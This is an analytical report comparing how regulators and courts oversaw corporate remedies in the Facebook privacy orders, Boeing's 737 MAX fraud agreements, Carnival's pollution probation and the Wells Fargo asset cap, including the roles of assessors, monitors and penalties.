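The FTC reopened its investigation of Facebook in March 2018. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. The complaint alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their privacy settings and about what developers could see, and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. He wrote that the allegations raised doubts about whether American privacy law was adequate, but he deferred to the government's decision to settle.

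The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) still lets Facebook choose the assessor, subject to an FTC veto, as the 2012 order did. It makes larger changes to what the assessor must do and who sees the result.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a board privacy committee |
| What the assessor must report | Certification that the controls work | How well each part of the program works, and any gaps or weaknesses |
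| Evidence | Whatever professional standards require | Specific evidence, with reasons why it is sufficient; no primary reliance on management's assertions |
| Who receives the reports | The FTC gets the first one, and later ones on request | The FTC gets every report within ten days of completion |
| Who can remove the assessor | No rule | A majority of the privacy committee must agree |

Facebook must also tell the assessor all material facts. The privacy committee consists of independent directors, who meet the assessor every quarter without management present. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order. They face personal civil and criminal penalties for any false certification, according to the FTC (2019).

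The FTC's three Republican commissioners approved the settlement. They argued that the penalty was far larger than any earlier privacy fine, that a court would probably have awarded much less, and that the new rules would take effect without years of litigation. Gray's study gives some support to their point about the courts, warning that nobody can be sure how a judge would count violations. At the 2018 maximum of $41,484 per violation, a single failure that lasted five years and counted once per day would cost about $76 million. If each of the 87 million affected users counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.6 trillion. No judge would impose a penalty that large, but $76 million would have been a poor result for the FTC.

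The two Democratic commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented. Chopra objected that Facebook would still earn its money by collecting personal data to target advertising, so it would have the same reason to break the rules. The order let the company decide how much data to collect and how to use it, as long as it documented its decisions. He also criticised the settlement for releasing Facebook and its executives from a wide range of other claims. Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, and wanted stronger limits on how the company collects, uses and shares data.

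The order's rules for new products support Chopra's complaint about discretion. Before launching a product that poses a material privacy risk, Facebook must describe the risk, list the safeguards it considered and rejected, and give its reasons. It may then launch the product anyway. The written record makes a later violation easier to prove and a false certification riskier, but it restrains Facebook only if someone reads it and acts on it.

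The dissenters' doubts about the money are harder to assess. Facebook paid the $5 billion in cash, so the net penalty was close to the announced amount. It equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or about 27 days of revenue at the rate the company reported in the week of the settlement. The FTC published no estimate of what Facebook had gained from the violations, so it is unknown whether the penalty exceeded the gain.

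### What the new assessor found, and why

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021 in more than 230 pages, while PwC's 2017 report had covered two years in 54. In a cover letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) emphasised the favourable findings, including that the redesigned program was "appropriately comprehensive" and had the main foundations in place. MLex obtained the report's summary through a freedom of information request. Its article *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reported that Protiviti had also found gaps and weaknesses, and had concluded that "substantial additional work is required".

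The FTC later described these gaps in more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs, most of which remain secret. The public version of its summary omits even the number of gaps, but it does disclose that some concerned outside developers, the area that had led to the 2019 case.

PwC had already moved from a clean report to a critical conclusion under the old order, so the new order did not cause the change. In June 2019 it told Facebook that it could not complete its assessment for 2017 to 2019, and that if it had, it would have found the controls inadequate. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC criticised how Facebook authorised developers, handled privacy incidents, trained employees and vetted new products. By then Congress had questioned Zuckerberg and the FTC was investigating the company, so PwC would have risked its own reputation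 by giving Facebook another clean report.

Public scrutiny can therefore produce a critical report without any change in the rules, but an agency can't rely on a scandal before every assessment. Two of the 2020 changes probably made a lasting difference. First, Protiviti had to look for gaps, so it could report a partial failure as an ordinary finding. PwC's main task had been to certify that the controls worked, and a firm with that task must either approve the program or refuse to. Second, the 2020 order describes the privacy program in much more detail, which gave Protiviti a standard that Facebook had not written alone.

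The ban on relying mainly on management's assertions may have helped too. Protiviti stated that it had followed this rule, but the redactions make that hard for outsiders to check. Facebook picked and paid the assessor under each order, so that cannot explain the change. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because Protiviti reviewed the program in its first six months, when gaps are common.

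The new assessments still mainly examine the privacy program. Two failures that the FTC listed separately show why outcome tests matter. One involved Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13 in which parents approve each contact. For about a year, when a child on an Android phone started a group chat with several approved friends, the app did not check whether those friends had permission to talk to one another. A tester with three accounts could have found the error in minutes.

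The other failure involved a fix that Facebook had designed itself. In April 2018, in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, it announced that apps would lose access to a person's data if that person had not used them for 90 days. Some apps kept receiving this data until June 2020. Facebook disclosed the problem the following month.

### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a third version of the order. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Meta (formerly Facebook) had not set up an effective privacy program and had misled users about the 90-day limit and Messenger Kids. The new version would bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18 and from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps.

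The launch ban would have changed Meta's incentives more than any of the paperwork. In 2021 a critical report had few consequences for the company beyond the work of fixing the gaps, but under the proposal it could have held up every new product. Meta would have had a strong reason to close the gaps quickly, but also to pick a lenient assessor and argue over which gaps were material, so the FTC's veto over the choice of assessor would have mattered much more.

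Meta called the proposal baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy program, according to the Insurance Journal (2023). The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report, only the first in a series. This criticism is reasonable because the order's timetable made the next assessment due by about the start of July 2023, so the FTC could have had newer evidence by waiting two months. A later improvement would not have excused the earlier violations, but it would have weakened the case for a launch ban.

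Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the proposal, questioned whether the rule on minors' data had enough to do with the original violations. Critics of Volkswagen's charging investment had made a similar objection. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, noted that the proposed order would be the third to come from a single complaint more than a decade old.

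The law lets the FTC change an order when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta had consented to the 2020 changes but opposed the new ones. It sued, arguing that the procedure violated the Constitution. In March 2024, a federal judge in Washington refused to halt the FTC's case while the suit continued. Meta then filed a 179-page response with the FTC.

If the FTC can add strict terms without a company's consent, other companies will be more reluctant to settle. If it cannot, it may be bound for 20 years by a remedy it accepted when it knew least about the company's systems. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (January 2025) addresses the agency's power to impose changes.

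Of the three commissioners who had voted for the proposal, Lina Khan, the chair, left office in January 2025, and President Trump dismissed Bedoya and Slaughter in March. The FTC can also loosen old orders, and later that year it withdrew one against Rytr, an AI writing service. In 2026 it was investigating AI developers. Unless the FTC replaces the 2020 order on Facebook, Meta must keep commissioning privacy assessments until 2040.

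## Boeing: from self-reporting to a consultant of its own choosing

After Facebook broke its first privacy order, the FTC replaced it with a stricter one. Boeing also broke its first agreement with the government, but the Justice Department later eased its proposed terms. It first proposed a monitor whom prosecutors would choose, and a year later it accepted a consultant whom Boeing would propose.

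The case concerns the 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, had to decide how much extra training pilots of older 737s needed to fly it. Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of that deception, the FAA based its decision on incomplete information. Boeing saved $243.6 million because pilots did not have to train in full-flight simulators. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

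### Three years of self-reporting

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and on the same day agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing had to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud against regulators and airlines. If it did so, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge six months after the agreement ended.

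The agreement did not include an outside monitor. Boeing tested its own programme, met prosecutors at least once a quarter and sent them a yearly report. The Justice Department considered this sufficient partly because, in its view, the misconduct had not been widespread and senior managers had not helped with it.

The victims' families later asked for an independent monitor. According to JD Supra's *The Boeing Plea Agreement*, the Justice Department and Boeing both opposed the request. The department told the court that it was "best positioned" to judge Boeing's compliance because its fraud section had compliance experts. Boeing said the existing system was working and that another monitor would duplicate it.

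On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing, and that Boeing had no record of its workers removing the panel in the factory. That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement.

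An attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Boeing had made real improvements, such as training employees to be open with regulators, but it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, one of its employees certifies to the FAA that the aircraft is airworthy, relying on the records of how workers built it. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing warned in its own safety assessments that out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. If workers miss a step and complete it later, for instance, they may have to take out parts and put them back. Boeing's compliance staff took no part in these assessments, so they never considered whether such work could also lead to false records.

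Boeing therefore knew about the manufacturing risk but had not classified it as a fraud risk, so a report on its anti-fraud programme could easily leave it out. An outside monitor who reviewed only Boeing's policies for dealing with regulators might also have missed it. The monitor would have had a better chance of finding it by testing the records themselves, for example by picking 50 aircraft, looking for parts that workers had removed and reinstalled, and checking whether the records mentioned this work.

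### A monitor chosen by prosecutors

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve three years of probation under an independent monitor. Under the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), prosecutors would invite applications on a public website and select six qualified candidates. Boeing could reject one, and prosecutors would choose the monitor from the other five. Candidates had to disclose any past work for Boeing, its competitors or the victims' families. The monitor would report to prosecutors every year and publish a summary.

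Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), he objected to how prosecutors would choose the monitor and how little say the court would have.

Prosecutors had promised to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The Justice Department assured O'Connor that it would choose on merit alone, but he did not believe that it would ignore race, because the presidential order it relied on included race in its definition of diversity. He also feared that Boeing would consider race when it struck a candidate. Law professors said in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) that he had gone further than necessary on this point.

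O'Connor's objection about the court's role was stronger. Boeing's probation required it to hire the monitor but not to follow the monitor's recommendations. If Boeing ignored them, prosecutors would decide what to do, and O'Connor could not treat it as a breach of probation. The Justice Department said this arrangement would save the probation office's resources and pointed to its own record of overseeing monitors. O'Connor replied that the department had already supervised Boeing for three years and that, if Boeing had breached the agreement, that attempt had failed. Experts quoted in ABC News' *The judge handling Boeing's plea deal asks Justice Department to explain* also thought a monitor could improve safety more if it was truly independent and could report directly to the court.

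The parties could have met both objections by deleting the diversity clause and making the monitor's recommendations a condition of probation. But O'Connor could only reject the agreement, not make the parties return with a stricter one. At a hearing that October, prosecutors had defended the plea as the best the government could do, according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024). After President Trump took office in January 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea.

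### A consultant proposed by Boeing

Prosecutors and Boeing signed the non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, less than a month before Boeing's trial was due to start. Boeing had to propose an "independent compliance consultant", and the Justice Department could approve or reject the candidate "based solely" on a short list of qualifications. The consultant needed experience with fraud law and corporate compliance, could have no ongoing interest in Boeing, and had to promise not to work for the company for two years after the agreement ended.

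The Justice Department therefore couldn't reject a well-qualified candidate for being too lenient. Suppose six qualified candidates differ only in how strict they are. The plea agreement would have let Boeing strike out the strictest, but prosecutors could still have chosen the second strictest. Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing can propose the most lenient, and prosecutors have no grounds to refuse.

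The consultant observes Boeing's tests of its own programme, recommends improvements and writes at least two reports for prosecutors, which normally stay confidential. Boeing can decline a recommendation if it explains why. The consultant does not review how Boeing designs or builds aircraft, because the Justice Department left that to the FAA.

This arrangement still involves more outside checking than the 2021 agreement did. The consultant must report apparent crimes directly to prosecutors and tell them if Boeing withholds information without good reason. At the end of the term, Boeing's chief executive must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations, and a knowingly false certificate would be a crime.

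### The money

| | 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 2024 plea agreement (rejected) | 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Payments to victims' families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Payments to airlines | $1.77 billion | None | None |
| Boeing's spending on its own compliance, quality and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |

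Because the plea agreement never took effect, Boeing's fines in the case total $487.2 million.

*Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (Levin, 2021) reported the first agreement's headline value of $2.5 billion. About 70% of that was compensation for airlines, which had lost money because regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the crashes. Boeing would probably have had to pay them much of this anyway. *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe* (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski) reported that Boeing recorded a new charge of only $743.6 million when it announced the agreement. This equals the fine plus the families' fund, because Boeing had already set aside money for the airlines.

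The 2021 fine equalled what Boeing had saved through the deception, and the second fine brought the total to twice that amount. By the same calculation as for Citigroup, even the two fines together would deter a company only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 50%. The crashes and the grounding, however, cost Boeing far more than either fine.

The 2025 agreement had a headline value of about $1.14 billion, including $455 million (40%) that Boeing had to spend on itself. In the net-sanction model, the $455 million counts as a sanction only to the extent that Boeing would not have spent it otherwise. According to the plea agreement, this was about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme in 2024. Over three years, $455 million is about $152 million a year, which implies planned spending of about $87 million a year and an increase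 of $65 million a year, or $195 million in total.

Even $195 million is probably too high. The comparison covers only the compliance programme, but Boeing can also count spending on quality and safety, which any aircraft maker needs. The FAA had already required Boeing to plan improvements to both, and the agreement does not exclude spending that a regulator requires. Volkswagen, by contrast, could not claim charging projects that the law already required. Boeing can also count money it spent from July 2024, ten months before it signed. The clause in the 2025 agreement that sets the $455 million no longer includes a comparison with planned spending.

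The fine and the payments to families come to $688 million, which is the net sanction if none of the $455 million in required investment was additional. If $195 million was additional, the net sanction was $883 million. Both figures ignore what Boeing gains from the spending, such as having less faulty work to redo. The investment requirement may still help passengers, because it stops managers from cutting these budgets below a certain level, but it adds little to the punishment.

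### Why the judge dismissed the case

The Justice Department asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, and some of the families objected. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor agreed with several of their arguments but dismissed the case.

The families argued that Boeing was escaping independent monitoring and buying its way out of a conviction. O'Connor agreed about the monitoring. Prosecutors had insisted in 2024 that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but in 2025 they trusted it to pick its own consultant. He called this worse than the plea agreement, which he said would have given Boeing "veto power" over the choice of monitor. That overstates Boeing's power under the plea agreement, since it could have rejected only one of six candidates, but the 2025 agreement did give it more control.

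Prosecutors defended the agreement as a certain and immediate result in a case they might lose at trial. They pointed out that a jury had acquitted a former Boeing test pilot of fraud over the same aircraft in 2022, and that Boeing might dispute that it had breached the 2021 agreement. O'Connor called the risk of losing "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime, and Boeing had agreed that prosecutors alone would decide whether it had breached the 2021 agreement. The pilot's case also differed, because he had argued that Boeing made him a scapegoat for its own failures.

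The confession makes O'Connor's argument persuasive, although a trial and appeals would have taken time. Prosecutors also said they had obtained the maximum fine, but the families disputed this. By law, the maximum is twice the gain or the loss from the offence, whichever is larger, and prosecutors calculated it from Boeing's $243.6 million saving. Using the $1.77 billion that Boeing agreed to pay the airlines would have raised the maximum to $3.54 billion, but prosecutors would have had to prove that the deception, and not only the faulty design, caused that loss.

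The families also warned that prosecutors could no longer enforce the agreement, because the time limit for bringing the charge again had passed. The agreement extends that limit only for charges that had not already expired when Boeing signed it. O'Connor did not decide whether the families were right. If they were, Boeing could break the agreement without facing trial on the original charge.

O'Connor concluded that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. But appeals court rulings allowed him to refuse a dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, had given no real reasons or had neglected the victims' right to be consulted. A judge may reject a plea agreement as too lenient, but O'Connor could hardly review the non-prosecution agreement that the Justice Department had switched to. The department had also promised Boeing that it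 would not prosecute even if he refused the dismissal. He declined the families' request to appoint a special prosecutor.

Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families actively supported the agreement and dozens more did not object, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The agreement offered families an equal share of the $444.5 million fund, about $1.28 million per victim, and an end to the criminal case. Under the plea agreement, the court would have set compensation, and Boeing could have contested the amount.

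### The appeal

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected the opposing families' appeal in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether dismissing the case was a good decision. The court refused to rehear the case in May.

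Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, called the ruling a "bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). O'Connor had found in 2022 that prosecutors broke the law by negotiating the first agreement without telling the families. When the families sought a remedy in 2023, the appeals court told them it was too early, and by 2026 it was too late. Cassell was writing about his own case, but his complaint about the timing is fair, because the families never received a remedy for the violation O'Connor found.

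### The FAA's production cap

The FAA also restricted Boeing independently of the three agreements. In January 2024, weeks after the door plug accident, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 737 MAX aircraft a month. It then gave the company 90 days to write a plan for improving quality and safety. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of progress, including the hours workers spent redoing faulty work and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left the factory. The number of unfinished jobs tracks the out-of-sequence work cited in the breach finding.

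Boeing wrote the plan, so the FAA was also relying on a self-designed remedy. But the FAA could check whether the plan was working without depending on Boeing's reports. Its inspectors audit the factories, investigate complaints and can talk freely to Boeing's employees, as Manufacturing Dive reported. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA let Boeing build 42 aircraft a month.

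The cap gave Boeing a much stronger financial reason to improve than the $455 million requirement did. If an airline pays $50 million for a 737 MAX, four more aircraft a month bring in $2.4 billion of revenue a year, about ten times the 2025 fine. That figure overstates the cost of the cap, because much of the revenue would be spent on building the aircraft and some sales might only be delayed. For much of the period, quality problems and a strike kept production below the cap of 38 a month, so the cap made no difference. It began to matter in mid-2025, when Boeing reached the limit and wanted to build more.

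The FAA's ordinary penalties are much smaller. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials and some violations connected with the door plug accident, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

The Justice Department cited the FAA's closer oversight as one reason for accepting the 2025 agreement. A monitor who inspected factories would have duplicated some of the FAA's work. But the FAA was the agency that Boeing had deceived, and it had not caught the factory problems before the accident. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's head, told the Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on paperwork audits. That October, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's processes for identifying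 and resolving Boeing's production problems were still not effective.

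## Carnival and Wells Fargo: orders under which failure cost the company

Reed O'Connor had objected that Boeing's monitor would answer to prosecutors and not to his court. In a pollution case in Miami against Princess Cruise Lines, a subsidiary of Carnival, the world's largest cruise operator, the monitor did report to the judge, and she penalised the company twice for breaking its probation. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises large American banking groups, made failure much more expensive for Wells Fargo. In 2018 it barred the bank from growing until it had carried out an approved repair, much as the FAA limited Boeing's production.

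### Carnival's second compliance plan

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the Caribbean Princess reported that the crew had pumped oily waste into the sea through a "magic pipe" that bypassed the ship's pollution controls. Engineers ran clean seawater through the controls at the same time to create a false record. The ship had been dumping waste illegally since 2005. The chief engineer told his subordinates that unloading it in port cost too much, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*. After the report, senior engineers removed the pipe and told the crew to lie.

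Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies in December 2016. The following April, Patricia Seitz, a federal judge in Miami, imposed a $40 million penalty and five years of probation. Princess and Carnival had to follow an environmental compliance plan that covered every Carnival ship authorised to operate in US waters, 75 of them by the end of the first year.

Carnival had already pleaded guilty to falsifying pollution records in 2002, and the dumping on the Caribbean Princess began while the compliance plan from that case still applied. In a letter to the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines, Seitz (2022) quoted an employee who said the company "took their foot off the gas" when the first plan ended early, in 2006.

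The new plan required a monitor to judge the company's overall progress and an outside firm to audit its ships and offices. Carnival paid for both and proposed three candidates for each job, and the government chose among them. Steven Solow, the Washington lawyer who became the monitor, was Carnival's first choice by far, according to the U.S. *Government's Final Status Report* (2022).

Carnival then tried to limit what Solow and the auditor could do. It drafted contracts that defined their work narrowly, asked to see audits in advance, and used the budget to restrict ship visits. It also said security rules made unannounced audits impossible. A violator can therefore accept a strict monitor and still weaken the monitoring through the contract. Prosecutors concluded that they and the court should review such contracts, including the budgets.

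### Cleaning up before the auditor arrived

From June 2017, Carnival sent teams to ships about a week before scheduled audits to find and fix problems. It did not tell the monitor or the auditor, and the teams left no known reports. An internal email that prosecutors later cited shows that staff at Carnival's German line AIDA wanted to board a ship a week early to "manage issues before the audits and avoid findings", as the Miami Herald's *Federal judge threatens to temporarily block Carnival ships from docking* reports.

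Repairing a ship before an audit does some good, but auditors inspect some ships to learn about all of them. Suppose 15 of the 75 ships have faulty equipment and the auditor inspects 30. The auditor should find about six faulty ships, suggesting that nine more remain among the other 45. If a team repairs those six the week before the audit, the auditor finds none and nobody looks for the other nine.

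Solow discovered the visits, and his first annual report cites interviews with employees as its source. At a hearing in December 2017, Carnival promised Seitz it would stop. A second secret programme began five days later and ran until March 2018. It came to light at another hearing that April, according to the Court Appointed Monitor (2018). Carnival's compliance manager, whose job was to carry out the plan, had not known about the second programme.

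Carnival also tried to narrow the definition of a "major non-conformity", the plan's term for a serious failure, to exclude problems it had found and fixed itself. This was a reasonable argument in one respect, since a company that gets a bad mark for every fault it finds has less reason to look. But the change would have removed serious faults from the figures the court used to judge the fleet. The auditor could instead have listed self-reported problems separately. After the government rejected the proposal, a Carnival executive who had been a Coast Guard officer asked his former colleagues there to support it.

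### The threat to close the ports

In March 2019, the probation office, which supervises offenders for the court, asked Seitz to revoke Carnival's probation. Neither Carnival's chairman, Micky Arison, nor its chief executive, Arnold Donald, attended the hearing that April. Seitz complained that "the people at the top are treating this as a gnat" and said she was considering temporarily barring Carnival's ships from American ports.

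In June, with both men in court, the company admitted six violations. Two concerned the ship visits, and the others included falsifying training records and dumping plastic in the Bahamas. It paid $20 million and accepted 15 audits a year on top of about 37. It would also owe up to $10 million a day if it missed deadlines for reorganising its compliance staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*.

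The daily fine was a much stronger incentive than the penalty. The Miami Herald reported that Carnival made a profit of $3.2 billion in its 2018 financial year, which is about $8.8 million a day. The table compares the sanctions with that figure, which is too high for the pandemic years, when Carnival lost money.

| Sanction | Amount | Equivalent in 2018 profit |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, 2017 | $40 million | 4.6 days |
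| First probation violations, 2019 | $20 million | 2.3 days |
| Second probation violation, 2022 | $1 million | Under 3 hours |
| Missed deadlines under the 2019 settlement | Up to $10 million a day | 1.1 days for each day late |

Seitz wrote that the fines alone had limited effect, and that Carnival's leaders became personally involved only after she threatened to close the ports. She also called this a "nuclear option" and not very practical. A ban would have stranded passengers and hurt ports and crew who had done nothing wrong, so Carnival could reasonably doubt that she would impose one. The threat worked anyway, perhaps because even a small chance of losing the American market outweighed any fine.

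She also made changes that were easier to carry out. Arison and Donald had to attend the quarterly hearings, and employees around the world could listen by phone. The monitor's reports were public from May 2019, after the Miami Herald asked for them and Carnival did not object. Solow found that employees then became more willing to talk, because they could see that their complaints reached the court and that he protected their identities. Opponents of publication often argue that it makes employees less candid.

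### Investigators who answered to the people they investigated

The compliance plan also required Carnival to set up an independent group to investigate incidents. In October 2021 the monitor and auditor told Seitz that the company still had not done so properly. Managers limited what the investigators could examine and delayed their draft reports. In at least one case, an executive who was the subject of hotline complaints was invited to comment on the draft.

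Carnival admitted this second violation in January 2022 and paid $1 million. The group now had to report to a committee of the board and could open investigations itself. Carnival would pay $100,000 a day for missed deadlines, rising to $500,000 a day after ten days, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*. Arison and Donald had signed a statement of facts that quoted the monitor and auditor, who blamed a culture of avoiding uncomfortable information. When Seitz asked whether they agreed, they tried to treat that finding as an opinion.

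Carnival met every early deadline, but the Court Appointed Monitor (2022) and the auditor still doubted some of the results. For example, Carnival had promised that its investigators would accept a claim if it was more likely true than not. It wrote this standard into its manual but added that "verifiable facts" had to support the evidence, so some investigators thought that statements made in interviews were not enough. Heavy daily fines can make a company finish a task on time, but someone still has to check whether it did the task well.

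### What five years of supervision achieved

The auditor carried out 151 audits on ships and 31 on shore. It recorded 1,011 findings, all but 20 of which were resolved. In the first year, Solow knew of no ship that had repeated the original crime of bypassing the equipment, discharging oily waste and hiding it. But that same year the company's ships made more than 55 other prohibited discharges, and records were falsified in at least four known cases.

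Solow wrote in his closing letter of April 2022 that the risk of similar failures had probably fallen but was still significant. His team's expert surveyed more than 75,000 employees in 2018 and 2019 and more than 55,000 in 2021. The scores improved, but the company stayed at "Apathetic", the second lowest of five levels. Employees were still falsifying maintenance records in the final year.

The letter also shows how little a senior visitor may learn. In October 2021 Arison told Seitz that "what I hear in the court is not the company that I run" and described a friendly two-day visit to a new ship, the Mardi Gras. A later internal investigation found that crew on that ship had been bagging treated sewage by hand, day and night, in a room that reached 100 degrees Fahrenheit. One day, dangerous gas had forced them to evacuate.

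The best evidence that supervision helped comes from a comparison in Seitz's letter. One Carnival line stopped calling at American ports and so left the probation. Its culture scores appeared to weaken while those of the supervised lines improved. But the comparison includes only one such line, and the pandemic affected parts of the business differently. Seitz and Solow were also judging a process they had run themselves.

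Probation ended in April 2022 because the law allows no more than five years. Seitz was still unsure whether the improvements would last, and employees feared that managers would cut back once the court stopped watching. A company that expects oversight to end by a fixed date has a reason to resist until then. Carnival disputed the scope and budget of the monitor's work in the first year, and its leaders resisted him for about two years, but that time counted towards the five.

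### An order that ended only when the repair worked

In 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185 million after its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank later raised that estimate to 3.5 million and admitted that it had charged car buyers for insurance they did not need. In February 2018 the Fed indefinitely capped the bank's total assets at their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. Those assets were mainly loans, securities and cash, so the bank could replace old loans with new ones but could not grow.

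Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans to improve its board's oversight and its control of risk. To have the cap removed, it had to get the Fed's approval for the plans, adopt them and carry them out. An outside firm would then review the work, and the Fed would decide whether the results were good enough. The bank therefore designed its own remedy, but the cap continued to restrict it for as long as the design or the work fell short.

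Under an ordinary order, a company usually gains from delay. Suppose a repair costs $2 billion and the company can earn 5% a year on unspent money. Delaying the repair by a year earns it $100 million. If a cap also costs the company $1 billion a year in lost profit, the same delay leaves it $900 million worse off.

The cap also shifted the burden of proof to the bank. In most of the earlier cases, the regulator had to find and prove a breach before the company paid anything more. Here the cap kept costing the bank money until it had shown that the repair worked. The bank could still try to mislead the reviewers, so the Fed needed a reliable review, but an inconclusive one left the cap in place.

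### What the cap cost

The cap cost Wells Fargo little at first. The bank initially told investors that the cap would reduce its 2018 profits by $300 million to $400 million, and within months it lowered the estimate to less than $100 million. At that level, delay in the example above would have cost the bank almost nothing. The cost grew as competitors expanded and Wells Fargo could not. In August 2020 Bloomberg estimated that the cap had cost the bank about $4 billion in profit.

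A comparison with Bank of America gives a rough estimate of the profit Wells Fargo lost. Bank of America's assets grew by 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, from $2.28 trillion to $3.26 trillion. At the same rate, Wells Fargo would have finished 2024 with about $840 billion more in assets than it had in 2017. If that gap opened evenly, it averaged $420 billion over the seven years. At a typical large-bank profit of 1% of assets a year, the loss comes to about $29 billion, and at 0.5% it comes to about $15 billion. The lower rate may be more realistic, because much of the growth came from pandemic deposits that banks invested at low interest.

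Both figures could be too high. The scandals would probably have slowed the bank's growth even without a cap, and Wells Fargo returned capital to its shareholders that a larger bank would have had to keep. But even $15 billion is about 80 times what the bank paid in 2016. None of this money went to the public or the cheated customers, and some of the lost business went to other banks. The cap's value to the public therefore depended almost entirely on whether it led to the repair.

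### Rejected plans and a change of management

Under the original order, the outside review was expected by the end of September 2018. The Fed rejected the bank's first plan that year. Tim Sloan, the chief executive, told investors in 2018 that he expected the cap to end in the first half of 2019, and in January 2019 he moved that estimate to the end of the year or later. He left in March 2019.

*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, examined the bank's response to five orders from three regulators. The staff found that the board had let managers repeatedly submit seriously deficient plans and had failed to hold them to account, and that Sloan had given Congress inaccurate and misleading testimony about the bank's progress. The report also criticised regulators because they had known about serious problems for years before the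 public did. The board's chair and another director resigned within days of its publication.

These findings weaken the case for the cap, because after two years under it the bank still had not written an acceptable plan. Sloan and the board may have underestimated what the Fed wanted or expected it to accept less. Either way, a strong incentive was not enough when managers did not know how to make the repairs or did not believe they had to.

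Charles Scharf, who had run two other large financial companies, became chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2019 and replaced most of the senior managers. Bloomberg reported in February 2021 that the Fed had accepted the bank's plan, three years after the order. Carrying out the plan and completing the outside review took over four more years. On 3 June 2025 the Fed announced that Wells Fargo had met the conditions and removed the cap. It left the rest of the order in place, including a second outside review to test whether the improvements would last. The bank gave each of its roughly 215,000 full-time employees $2,000 to mark the cap's removal.

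### Limits of the approach

Customers bore some of the harm from the delay. When the government began subsidising loans to small businesses in April 2020, Wells Fargo said the cap limited it to $10 billion of them. The Fed then excluded these loans from the cap, but required the bank to give up its profits on them. Wells Fargo also turned away deposits from large companies during the pandemic. These customers could usually go to another bank. Passengers and ports could not have replaced Carnival's ships as easily, which is one reason a growth cap is a more believable threat than a port ban.

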